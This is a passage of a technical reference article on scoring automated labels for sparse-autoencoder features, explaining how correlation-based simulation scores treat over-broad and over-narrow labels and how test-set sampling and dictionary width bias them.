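# Explain-then-simulate scores for neural features and their sensitivity to feature granularity

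## Features, dictionary size and the labelling pipeline

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the internal units of a neural network respond to. In its best-known form, one language model is given texts on which a unit is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, given only that description, predicts where the unit will be active in other texts. The score is higher when the predictions are closer to the unit's actual activity. Researchers adopted the method because modern networks have far too many units to inspect by hand, and they now also use average scores to compare different ways of finding units.

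### What a sparse autoencoder does

Single neurons are hard to describe because they often respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations. If they are right, a short description of a single neuron will be inadequate, and researchers should look for these directions instead.

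A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that looks for them. It takes the vector $x$ of the model's internal activations on one token (a word or a piece of a word) and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The encoder computes an activation value for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so that most features come out at exactly zero on any given token. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the features that remain:

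$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training looks for weights that make the following sum small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term measures how far the sum of directions is from the original vector. The second grows with the total activation, which encourages the SAE to use few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same design, with one matrix as both encoder and decoder.

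A feature here is one learned unit of an SAE. The number of features is the dictionary size, or width, and the researcher picks it before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Anthropic's later SAEs for its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes these sizes as surprising; its author's team mostly used twice as many features as the activation vector had dimensions.

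### Why wider dictionaries have rarer features

Two more quantities describe how an SAE behaves on a body of text. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Simple bookkeeping connects them. Take $T$ tokens and $n$ features, and let $a_{it}$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 otherwise. The firing rate of feature $i$ is

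$$p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_{it}$$

and L0 counts the same ones and zeros across all features:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} a_{it} = \sum_i p_i$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the mean firing rate:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{L_0}{n}$$

At a fixed L0, doubling the dictionary size halves the average firing rate. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines one SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, so its average feature fires on 0.36% of tokens, or one in 278. In a dictionary four times as wide with the same L0, the average feature would fire on about one token in 1,100.

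Some SAE designs fix the number of active features (L0) directly, so a wider dictionary must have a lower mean firing rate. Under the penalty above, L0 depends on training, and if it grew in proportion to dictionary size, the mean firing rate would stay the same.

The identity also fixes only the mean firing rate, and in real dictionaries the rates of individual features vary widely around it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports firing rates for dictionaries of 4,096 features with 64 active at a time, which puts the mean at 1.56%. The median rate was 0.8 to 1.0% for features the study classed as novel against a reference dictionary, and 2.5% or more for features shared with the reference.

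In larger dictionaries, a greater share of features rarely fire. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B model over 10 million tokens of web text. One of their SAEs had an L0 of 51. At that L0, the average feature in a dictionary of 131,000 should fire about 3,900 times on such a sample, but 30% of the features at that width fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. In the dictionary of 16,000 features for the same model, only around 10% fired fewer than 200 times. The choice of text explains part of this. On a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data, the shares for the wide dictionary dropped to 15% and 1%, respectively. Firing rates, and any scores that depend on them, therefore depend on the corpus used to measure them.

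### Splitting and absorption

The extra features in a wider dictionary often divide up what a single broader feature covers in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, and their clearest case concerns base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. At 4,096 features there are three. One fires preferentially on letters within base64, another on digits, and the third, which puzzled the researchers at first, responds to base64 strings that decode to readable text. At 16,384 features there are many more base64 features.

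The model's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a non-digit is likely to follow a token made of digits, and the digit feature shifts the model's predictions towards non-digits. Splitting can therefore uncover distinctions that the network uses. However, a larger dictionary does not always simply divide existing features into finer ones. In a family of features for mathematical and technical prose, Bricken and colleagues saw features merge as well as split as the dictionary grew.

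Feature absorption is a related problem in which a broad feature survives but fails to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. In the SAE with an L0 of 59, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that detects tokens beginning with "S" fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.81. But it does not fire on the token "short". A different feature, for variants of the word "short", fires instead and carries the information about the first letter along with the word. To check this, the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature. After that, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

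This happens because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so representing both separately takes two active features. By folding the first-letter direction into the "short" feature, the SAE reconstructs the activations just as well with one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's latent for the broader feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. On real SAEs, the rate of absorption rose with width and with sparsity.

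Both processes can leave a feature with a label that is too broad. If a small dictionary has one feature for base64, the label "base64 strings" fits it well. If three features replace it in a larger dictionary, the same label is too broad for each of them. Absorption causes a similar problem for a feature that has hardly changed. The label "words beginning with S" seems right and fits most examples, but the feature does not activate on "short".

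### The labelling pipeline

OpenAI introduced the procedure for writing and scoring labels in May 2023, slightly before it was used on SAEs. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote and tested labels for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000, about a third of one percent, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. One possible reason OpenAI gave is that a neuron may stand for many distinct concepts, which no short label can capture.

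According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues also adjusted directions in one layer of GPT-2 to raise the label score. These directions averaged 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. This hinted that directions would score higher than neurons, but they were optimised for the score, so their high average is not very surprising. SAE features are a fairer test because nothing in SAE training depends on labels.

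Cunningham and colleagues carried the procedure over to SAE features, and their version shows all its parts:

1. They ran the language model over 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations and picked five of them as examples.
3. GPT-4, the explainer, read the five examples with their activations and wrote a label.
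4. GPT-3.5, the simulator, read the label and predicted an activation for every token in ten other fragments, five of them highly activating and five random.
5. The correlation between predicted and true activations became the feature's score.

Among the first few features in one of their dictionaries, the label "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is below the average score for predictions unrelated to the feature. We can't tell from a low score alone whether the label is bad or the feature has no short description.

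Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the average score depends partly on how often features fire. Since wide dictionaries tend to have more very rare features, a rule like this is likely to exclude more of their features from the average.

Researchers have since varied every step. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude both write the explanations and simulate the activations. They drew examples from across the range of a feature's activations, because a unit that mixes several concepts can seem to represent only one if one inspects only its strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 examples and replaced token-by-token simulation with yes-or-no questions about whether a text fits the label, which take less compute. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, adopted that kind of test. *Does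 higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score as the share of held-out sequences on which the language model correctly predicts whether the feature is active. *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026) still used the same basic scheme. It sampled 1,000 features from each complete dictionary and fixed their labels before checking them against texts with and without the feature.

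### Broad features and broad labels

The word "broad" does double duty in this literature, and the two meanings come apart easily. A feature is broad if it fires on many inputs. A label is over-broad if it covers inputs on which its feature does not fire, however many or few those are. Let $F$ be the set of tokens on which a feature fires and $L$ the set of tokens that fit its label. The breadth of the feature is the size of $F$. The fit of the label depends on the overlap:

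$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|L|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F|}$$

An over-broad label has low precision and an over-narrow one has low recall. Neither fault follows from the size of $F$.

One of the base64 features shows how a description can be broader than the feature it describes. Bricken and colleagues wrote a mechanical test for base64 text and compared it with the letter-preferring base64 feature in their dictionary of 4,096 features. The correlation was only 0.38, which they attributed mostly to the test being too broad. For example, hexadecimal strings pass the test, but a separate feature responds to them. A similar test for DNA sequences, which have their own feature in that dictionary, reached a correlation of 0.8.

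The opposite mismatch occurs when a feature is broader than its name. For example, Anthropic named one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest examples are about the bridge. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the texts that activate the feature have nothing to do with the bridge, and the name gives a false sense of security.

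A single label can also be both too narrow and too broad for its feature. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training text. Of the tokens on which the feature fires, 81% are in Arabic script, so the label "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%. The tokens it misses mostly activate the feature weakly. The label is also too broad, because a different feature fires instead on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-".

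Over-broad labels have been a known problem since the method was introduced. Leo Gao, a co-author of the paper by Bills and colleagues, was the first to notice it, according to the paper's credits.

### The question about dictionary size

Researchers choose an SAE's width partly on the basis of interpretability. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation vector. It describes the smallest dictionary's features as broader and less interpretable, reports splitting and many dead features in the largest, and settles on 16 as the best balance. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a small dictionary summarises the features that a larger one would separate. If so, finding the "correct number" of features matters less than it might seem.

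A higher average label score at one dictionary size may not show that this size is better. Widening the dictionary changes how often features fire, how finely they divide a topic and how many gaps they have in their coverage, and any of these may affect the score. There are signs that firing rate does. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, reports that almost none of the features in a high-frequency band were crisply interpretable. This is weak evidence about language models, because it is a passing remark about one unusual model and its test was to pick the odd one out among five examples. Still, if scores depend on firing rate at all, two dictionaries of different widths can get different averages without either being a better account of the network.

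## How the simulation score is computed and how it treats broad and narrow labels

The simulation score is the correlation between a feature's true activations on some test texts and a language model's predictions of those activations from the feature's label. Whether the score favors broad or narrow labels depends partly on the algebra of correlation and partly on which texts the researcher puts in the test.

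### How a label becomes a list of numbers

In Cunningham and colleagues' protocol, the explainer reads five strongly activating 64-token fragments, with each token's activation shown beside it as a whole number from 0 to 10. This scale loses detail about weak activations, so a token that activates the feature at 4% of its maximum is shown as 0.

The simulator's prompt omits these numbers. It contains a few worked examples for other units, a warning that most activations will be 0, the label under test, and a new text with a placeholder beside each token where the number would go. At each placeholder, the simulator, a language model, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The scoring program uses these probabilities instead of having the simulator write out numbers. It takes the 15 most likely tokens, discards any that are not whole numbers from 0 to 10, and rescales the remaining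 probabilities to add up to 1. One pass of the model covers the whole text. A slower version sends a separate prompt for each token.

The prediction for token $t$ is the expected level, that is, the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities $\pi_t(\ell)$:

$$\hat{a}_t = \sum_{\ell=0}^{10} \ell\,\pi_t(\ell)$$

If the simulator gives 60% to level 0, 30% to level 5 and 10% to level 10, the prediction is 2.5, although the most likely level is 0. A token the simulator is unsure about therefore gets a low but nonzero prediction, which matters for over-broad labels.

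This method needs a model whose probabilities the researcher can access. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's public API returned probabilities for that model but not for GPT-4. The choice of simulator itself affects the score.

The researchers used ten test fragments totaling 640 tokens. They required even the five random fragments to show some variation in activation, so the feature fires somewhere in all ten. They considered purely random text the better test given a large enough sample, but in 640 random tokens, a feature that fires on 0.4% of tokens would fire only two or three times, and probably not strongly. Including top fragments solves that problem but changes how much an over-broad label lowers the score. The calculations below therefore start from natural text, where every kind of token appears as often as it does in the corpus.

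### The correlation

The score compares predictions with true activations over all tokens of all test texts at once. For texts $s$ and tokens $t$, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

where the bars denote means over every token of every text. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. The numerator is large when truth and prediction rise above their averages on the same tokens, and the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

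The Alignment Forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* illustrates the predictions with the words "the lawyer went to the court". Given the label "legal terminology", a simulator might predict 10 for "lawyer", 8 for "court" and 0 for the rest. If the feature's true activation is 3 on both words and 0 on the others, the correlation over the six tokens is 0.99, even though both non-zero predictions are far too high. If the feature fires only on "lawyer", the same predictions score 0.73.

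Pooling all the tokens differs from averaging separate scores for each text. In a text where the feature never activates, the true activations do not vary, so the correlation for that text is undefined. The text still counts in the pooled score, because any activity predicted there lowers it. The pooled score also reflects how well the predictions distinguish active texts from inactive ones, as well as how well they pick the right token within a text. Chen recomputed the pooled correlation from GPT-4's stored predictions for 400 neurons and matched OpenAI's published score for each one, up to rounding error.

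The predictions can be on any scale. If we multiply every prediction by a positive number $\alpha$ and add $\beta$, the mean prediction changes in the same way, so $\beta$ cancels in every difference from the mean. The factor $\alpha$ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and cancels too:

$$r(a,\ \alpha\hat{a}+\beta) = r(a,\hat{a}) \qquad (\alpha > 0)$$

This is why a simulator can use a scale from 0 to 10 even though the true activations are in different units. Bills and colleagues included a calibration step that fits a straight line from simulated levels to true activations, but Chen points out that this step leaves the score unchanged whenever the fitted slope is positive. If all of a simulator's predictions are three times too low, its score is the same as if they were on the right scale.

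Nonlinear transformations of the predictions generally change the score. If a feature's activations are 10, 2, 2 and 2 on four tokens of a long text and 0 on the rest, perfect predictions score 1. Squaring those predictions gives 100, 4, 4 and 4, which keeps the tokens in the same order of strength but lowers the score to about 0.965.

There is also a case with no score at all. If the simulator predicts the same value everywhere, the denominator is zero.

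### What a label of the wrong breadth costs

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares scoring formulas using a neuron that responds to pets and six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The recall and precision values in the table come from that paper, and the correlations were calculated for this reference.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
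|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.45 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet" and "cat", so neither measure alone identifies "pet" as the correct label. Correlation ranks "pet" first, but it is undefined for "animal" because every picture fits that label. Adding one picture of a car gives "animal" a correlation of 0.35, and adding a thousand pictures of non-animals brings it to 0.71. The penalty for an over-broad label therefore depends on how much of the test set falls outside that label.

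The general case needs only the definition of correlation, and the derivation here is again this reference's own. Let a feature be either on (1) or off (0), with firing rate $p$. Let its label cover every token on which it fires and others besides, $k$ times as many in total, and let the simulator predict 1 on every token that fits the label and 0 elsewhere. Truth and prediction are then both 1 on a share $p$ of tokens, so

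$$\text{cov} = p - p\cdot kp = p(1-kp)$$

The variance of the truth is $p(1-p)$ and that of the predictions is $kp(1-kp)$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives

$$r_{\text{broad}} = \frac{p(1-kp)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,kp(1-kp)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1-kp}{1-p}}$$

Now let the label be $k$ times too narrow, so that it covers a share $p/k$ of all tokens and the feature fires on every one of them. The same steps give

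$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p/k}}$$

When $p$ and $kp$ are both small, the second square root in each formula is close to 1, and a label with either mistake scores about $1/\sqrt{k}$. For a feature that fires on 0.4% of tokens, the exact score is 0.497 if the label is four times too broad and 0.499 if it is four times too narrow.

| Firing rate | $k$ | Too broad | Too narrow |
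|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 0.497 | 0.499 |
| 0.4% | 10 | 0.310 | 0.316 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.459 | 0.490 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.229 | 0.309 |

The broad label scores slightly lower. The difference becomes noticeable only for common features, where a label ten times too broad covers half of all tokens and so predicts very little.

For rare features, the firing rate barely affects the score. A feature that fires on 0.4% of tokens and one that fires on 0.04% both score about 0.5 if their labels are four times too broad. So on natural text, correlation does not by itself favour broad features over narrow ones if their labels fit equally well, though in practice they may not. If three features in a wider dictionary split the tokens of one base64 feature equally and all kept the label "base64 strings", each would score about $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, whereas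 the single feature could have scored 1.

Small gaps barely lower the score. In the earlier example of absorption, a feature for words beginning with "S" did not fire on "short". If "short" made up 2% of the tokens that fit the label, the label's precision would be 98% and its score about 0.99, which is too high to reveal the gap.

A label can also be too broad in one direction and too narrow in another. For rare on-off features, the correlation is then close to the geometric mean of precision and recall:

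$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$$

The score weights precision and recall equally. A label with 0.5 precision and 0.5 recall scores about 0.5, the same as one with 0.25 precision and perfect recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring metrics penalise both overly narrow and overly broad concepts. In one test, they made a correct concept too narrow by deleting half of its positive labels at random, and in the other they made it too broad by adding random positive labels until there were twice as many. A metric passed if its score fell by more than a small threshold for at least 90% of units in both tests. Correlation, computed on a uniform sample of inputs, fell for every idealised neuron they simulated. It also fell for 99.4% of real units from vision and language models when the positive labels were halved, and for 99.9% when they were doubled. Only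 four other metrics passed, including the F1 score.

Random extra positives only crudely imitate a label that is too general, since real near misses tend to resemble the feature's true inputs. But the researchers got essentially the same results when they used real broader categories instead.

Plain accuracy was among the metrics that failed. For the feature that fires on 0.4% of tokens, a label four times too broad is right on 98.8% of tokens and a label four times too narrow on 99.7%, because both correctly predict no activation on most tokens. Correlation subtracts the means, which largely removes the credit for these easy predictions.

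The two tests show only whether a score falls, and do not compare how much each mistake lowers it. By the formulas above, either halving or doubling a label's coverage lowers the score for a rare on-off feature from 1 to about 0.71.

### Strong and weak activations

Real features are not simply on or off, and this breaks the symmetry. Suppose a feature has four uses, equally common and all rare. It fires at 10 on the first and at 2 on each of the others. On sparse text both means are close to zero, and the correlation is nearly

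$$r \approx \frac{\sum a\,\hat{a}}{\sqrt{\sum a^2}\,\sqrt{\sum \hat{a}^2}}$$

with the sums running over the uses. A label that covers only the first use gets

$$r \approx \frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+2^2+2^2+2^2}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{112}} \approx 0.945$$

The label misses three quarters of the firings, which for an on-off feature would mean a score of about 0.5. This calculation and the next table are original to this reference.

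| What the simulator predicts | Share of firings covered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong use only | 25% | 0.945 |
| All four uses, at the same level | 100% | 0.756 |
| The three weak uses only | 75% | 0.327 |
| All four uses, at the right levels | 100% | 1 |

A label that correctly lists all four uses scores lower than the narrow one unless it also indicates which uses activate the feature only weakly. Explainers sometimes include this information. For example, one label GPT-4 wrote for Cunningham and colleagues describes a feature for "the number '5'" that also has "moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns", and it scored 0.57.

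The strong use counts heavily in the score because the activations are squared. In the example, the first use accounts for only a quarter of the firings but for 100 of the 112 units of squared activation. A label that covers only this use scores the square root of 100/112. A narrow label can therefore score very well on a broad feature that has one strong use.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature of roughly this kind. It fires mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations, but its weaker activations include other punctuation. The label "apostrophes" would be too narrow but would probably still score well. The Arabic script feature in the previous section is similar. Its label has a recall of 81%, which would limit the score to about 0.9 if the feature were simply on or off, but the missed tokens mostly have weak activations and should lower the score less than that.

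There is weak evidence of the effect across whole dictionaries. Cunningham and colleagues report that, over all layers and several dictionary sizes, a feature's score had a correlation of about 0.2 with the skew of its activations, a measure of how far the large values stretch out to one side, and only 0.02 with their variance. The correlation with skew would be expected if a few strong activations make a feature easier to score, but it has another possible cause. Cunningham and colleagues describe the features they studied as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few activations are much larger than the rest. They suggest that interference from other features is roughly normally distributed, so genuine features stand out by their heavy tails. If so, skewed features may score well because they are genuine, not because strong activations make them easier to score.

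Graded predictions can soften the penalty for a broad label in the same way, because the formula gives the same result when the true and predicted values are swapped. For example, a feature might fire at 10 on one kind of token and nowhere else, while its label also covers three other kinds that are equally common. If the simulator predicts 10 on all four, the score is about 0.5. If it predicts 10 on the right kind and 2 on the others, the score is 0.945. An over-broad label therefore lowers the score only slightly when the simulator can infer from the label's wording, or from the text, which cases are doubtful.

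OpenAI explains a score of at least 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". The qualifier "top-activating" matters because a label can reach 0.8 while missing most of the firings. For a rare on-off feature, a perfectly precise label must cover 64% of the firings to score 0.8. But if a feature has fifteen equally common uses, one that activates it at 10 and fourteen that activate it at 2, a label that covers only the strong use scores 0.80 while capturing one firing in fifteen.

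### The claim that simulation favours recall

The research group EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow. EleutherAI argues that a simulator given the broad label could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation.

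On natural text, the score formula does not inherently favour broad labels. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", that one "stop" in ten follows either word, and that "don't" accounts for half of those cases. If the feature is either on or off, the broad label "stop" covers ten times too many tokens and scores about 0.32, while the narrow label "stop after don't" covers half of the right tokens and scores about 0.71. Other proportions could reverse the order. Graded activations would, if anything, raise the narrow label's score, provided it names the context where the feature fires most strongly.

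EleutherAI's argument holds if the test texts contain few other uses of "stop". The formula depends on how far the label overshoots among the tokens in those texts. If nearly every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "won't", $k$ is close to 1 and the broad label scores almost as well as the correct one, however common the word is outside those texts.

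## How the choice of test texts lets over-broad labels pass

An over-broad label loses points only if the test includes a near miss, a text that fits the label but does not activate the feature. The best-known simulation scores come from small test sets built around a feature's strongest examples. When the feature is rare, these sets contain hardly any near misses.

### Why tests mix top and random texts

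The simplest test set is a uniform random sample of the corpus. A top-and-random set takes about half of its texts from a feature's strongest examples and the rest at random. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this design to Bills and colleagues and also find it in Anthropic's scores for SAE features. Cunningham and colleagues' ten test fragments mostly follow it too.

Test sets made up only of random passages are impractical for rare features. In a dictionary of 131,072 features with an L0 of 50, the average feature fires on about 0.04% of tokens. For such a feature, ten random 64-token passages have a 78% chance of containing no firings, which would leave the correlation undefined. A researcher would need about 52,000 tokens, or more than 800 passages, to expect twenty firings.

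Simulating that many passages is expensive. In July 2024, EleutherAI found that simulating one label on five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens. At that month's prices, simulation cost $4,700 per million features with GPT-4o mini and $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using 800 passages would multiply both figures by 160. Testing on a whole dataset is also difficult with human raters. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that crowdsourced ratings of a whole dataset are likely to be noisy because most inputs do not contain the concept, which is why many studies show raters only the strongest examples.

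Top passages guarantee that the feature fires at least sometimes in a test of only ten passages, but they mainly measure recall, or whether the label covers the feature's strong firings. Precision depends mostly on the random half, which would have to include passages that fit the label but don't make the feature fire.

### The label "stop"

EleutherAI took its "stop" example from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which attributes it to Bills and colleagues. In the 2024 paper's version, the feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" gets a high score.

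The error can be large. Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times per million tokens and 20 of these activate the feature. The label "stop" is then five times too broad, and on natural text it scores about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. Now suppose the test set has five top passages, each with one firing, and five random passages of 64 tokens. Natural text has 80 occurrences of "stop" per million tokens that don't activate the feature, so the 320 random tokens contain 0.026 of these on average. About 97.5% of such test sets have none in their random half. If the top passages have none either, the label "stop" scores 1, the same as the correct label.

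Even when a near miss turns up, the score barely falls. With five real firings and one false one, precision is 5/6 and the score is about 0.91. Lowering the score to 0.45 would take twenty near misses, and a researcher would need 250,000 random tokens to find that many.

Bills and colleagues warned that high-scoring labels could do very poorly on texts outside the distribution they had studied. The label "stop" would do poorly even on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues object that the score "disproportionately depends on recall" and add that the failure gets worse as autoencoders grow and features become sparser and more specific. They give no measurements for this second claim, but simple arithmetic supports it.

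### Why larger dictionaries hide more over-broad labels

Take a feature with firing rate $p$ and a label that covers all its firings but is $k$ times too broad. The label fits a share $kp$ of all tokens, and the feature fires on a share $p$, so near misses make up the remaining $(k-1)p$. A sample of $n$ random tokens therefore contains, on average,

$$m = n(k-1)p$$

near misses. The average feature in a dictionary of $D$ features has a firing rate of $L_0/D$, which gives

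$$m = \frac{n(k-1)L_0}{D}$$

At a fixed L0, doubling the dictionary size halves the number of near misses in the test. The table uses an L0 of 50, a label five times too broad and 320 random tokens.

| Dictionary size | Near misses in the random half | Chance of at least one | Score on the test set | Score on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.9 | 98% | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 65,536 | 0.98 | 62% | 0.92 | 0.45 |
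| 262,144 | 0.24 | 22% | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.06 | 6% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The test-set scores assume that there are five top passages with one firing each, and that the random half has the average number of firings and near misses. The label is equally faulty in every row. The fault lowers the score by 0.22 points in the smallest dictionary and by less than 0.01 in the largest, so a comparison of average scores would favour the largest dictionary by about 0.2 even though its labels are no better.

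These figures assume that every feature is either on or off and fires at the mean rate for its dictionary, and that the simulator follows the label exactly. Real firing rates vary widely, so even a very large dictionary has some common features whose over-broad labels a small test would catch. The figures also ignore near misses in the top passages. A passage that contains "don't stop" may well use "stop" in other ways too, which would lower the score. Clustering in the random passages has the opposite effect, because if a few passages use "stop" repeatedly and most never use it, fewer test sets contain any near misses, even though the average number stays the same.

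The table also holds $k$ constant, which may make large dictionaries look better than they are. When a feature splits, the explainer may give each new feature the old label. Suppose a label perfectly fits an average feature in the dictionary of 16,384, and a feature in the dictionary of 1,048,576 gets the same label but fires on only one in 64 of the tokens the label covers. The label is 64 times too broad for that feature and would score about 0.125 on natural text. The random half of the test contains about one near miss on average, so the test will often reveal some error, but the label's test score would still be about 0.92.

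### Tests with known answers

A simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues provides a check on the near-miss formula. They simulated idealised units and tested the effect of doubling a label's coverage, using top-and-random sets that each contained 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 random inputs. When a label covers twice as many inputs as it should, the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one near miss is $1-(1-p)^{25}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single random input is a near miss.

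| Firing rate | Runs in which the score fell | Predicted chance of a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The agreement suggests that the lack of near misses in the test texts explains nearly all of the failure. When the researchers halved the label's coverage instead, the top-and-random score fell every time.

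Results for real units are less clear-cut but show the same pattern. For bird attributes that each appear in at least 5% of the images, doubling the label's coverage lowered the top-and-random score for 93 to 94% of units. The score fell for only 47% of units for ImageNet classes, which each cover 0.1% of the images, and for 48% of output neurons in the language model GPT-2 small. The values near 50% probably reflect chance differences between samples, since the fault showed up in less than 3% of the idealised runs at a firing rate of 0.1%.

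Realistic over-broad labels may be somewhat easier to catch than those made with random additions. When the researchers replaced the random additions with the next broader category from WordNet, a database of word meanings, the share caught for ImageNet classes rose from 47% to 70%. With uniform sampling, it was above 99%.

The sampling matters most when broad and narrow labels compete. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues scored the output neurons of an image classifier, whose correct labels are known, against every label on a list. They measured how consistently correct pairs outscored wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. On 1,000 separate classes, uniform and top-and-random correlation both scored above 0.999. After the researchers added 400 units for broader categories, along with the matching labels, uniform correlation still scored 0.94, but top-and-random correlation dropped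 to 0.44.

The choice of formula can cause the same bias as the choice of texts. Averaged over eight sets of real units, these are the shares for which each score fell when the researchers halved or doubled the label's coverage:

| Score | Coverage halved | Coverage doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
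| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Balanced accuracy averages two accuracies, one on inputs that activate the unit and one on inputs that do not. An over-broad label for a rare unit barely lowers this score because the near misses it wrongly includes are a small part of all inactive inputs. For an ideal unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs, a label twice as broad as it should be lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005.

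None of the eight sets consisted of SAE features, and Oikarinen and colleagues treat their tests as a minimum requirement that a bad metric could still pass. But the dependence on firing rate follows from arithmetic, so it should carry over to SAEs.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL fire on all and only the texts that fit their original labels, and reported high error rates even for the most confident labels. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between these labels' high simulation scores and relatively low F1 scores to top-and-random sampling.

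### Why absorption produces over-broad labels

Absorption creates exceptions that the explainer is unlikely to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on words beginning with "S" but not on "short". The explainer reads passages in which this feature is active, and the active words all begin with "S". If "short" appears in a passage, its activation is 0, like that of most other tokens. The natural label is therefore "words beginning with S", which omits the exception.

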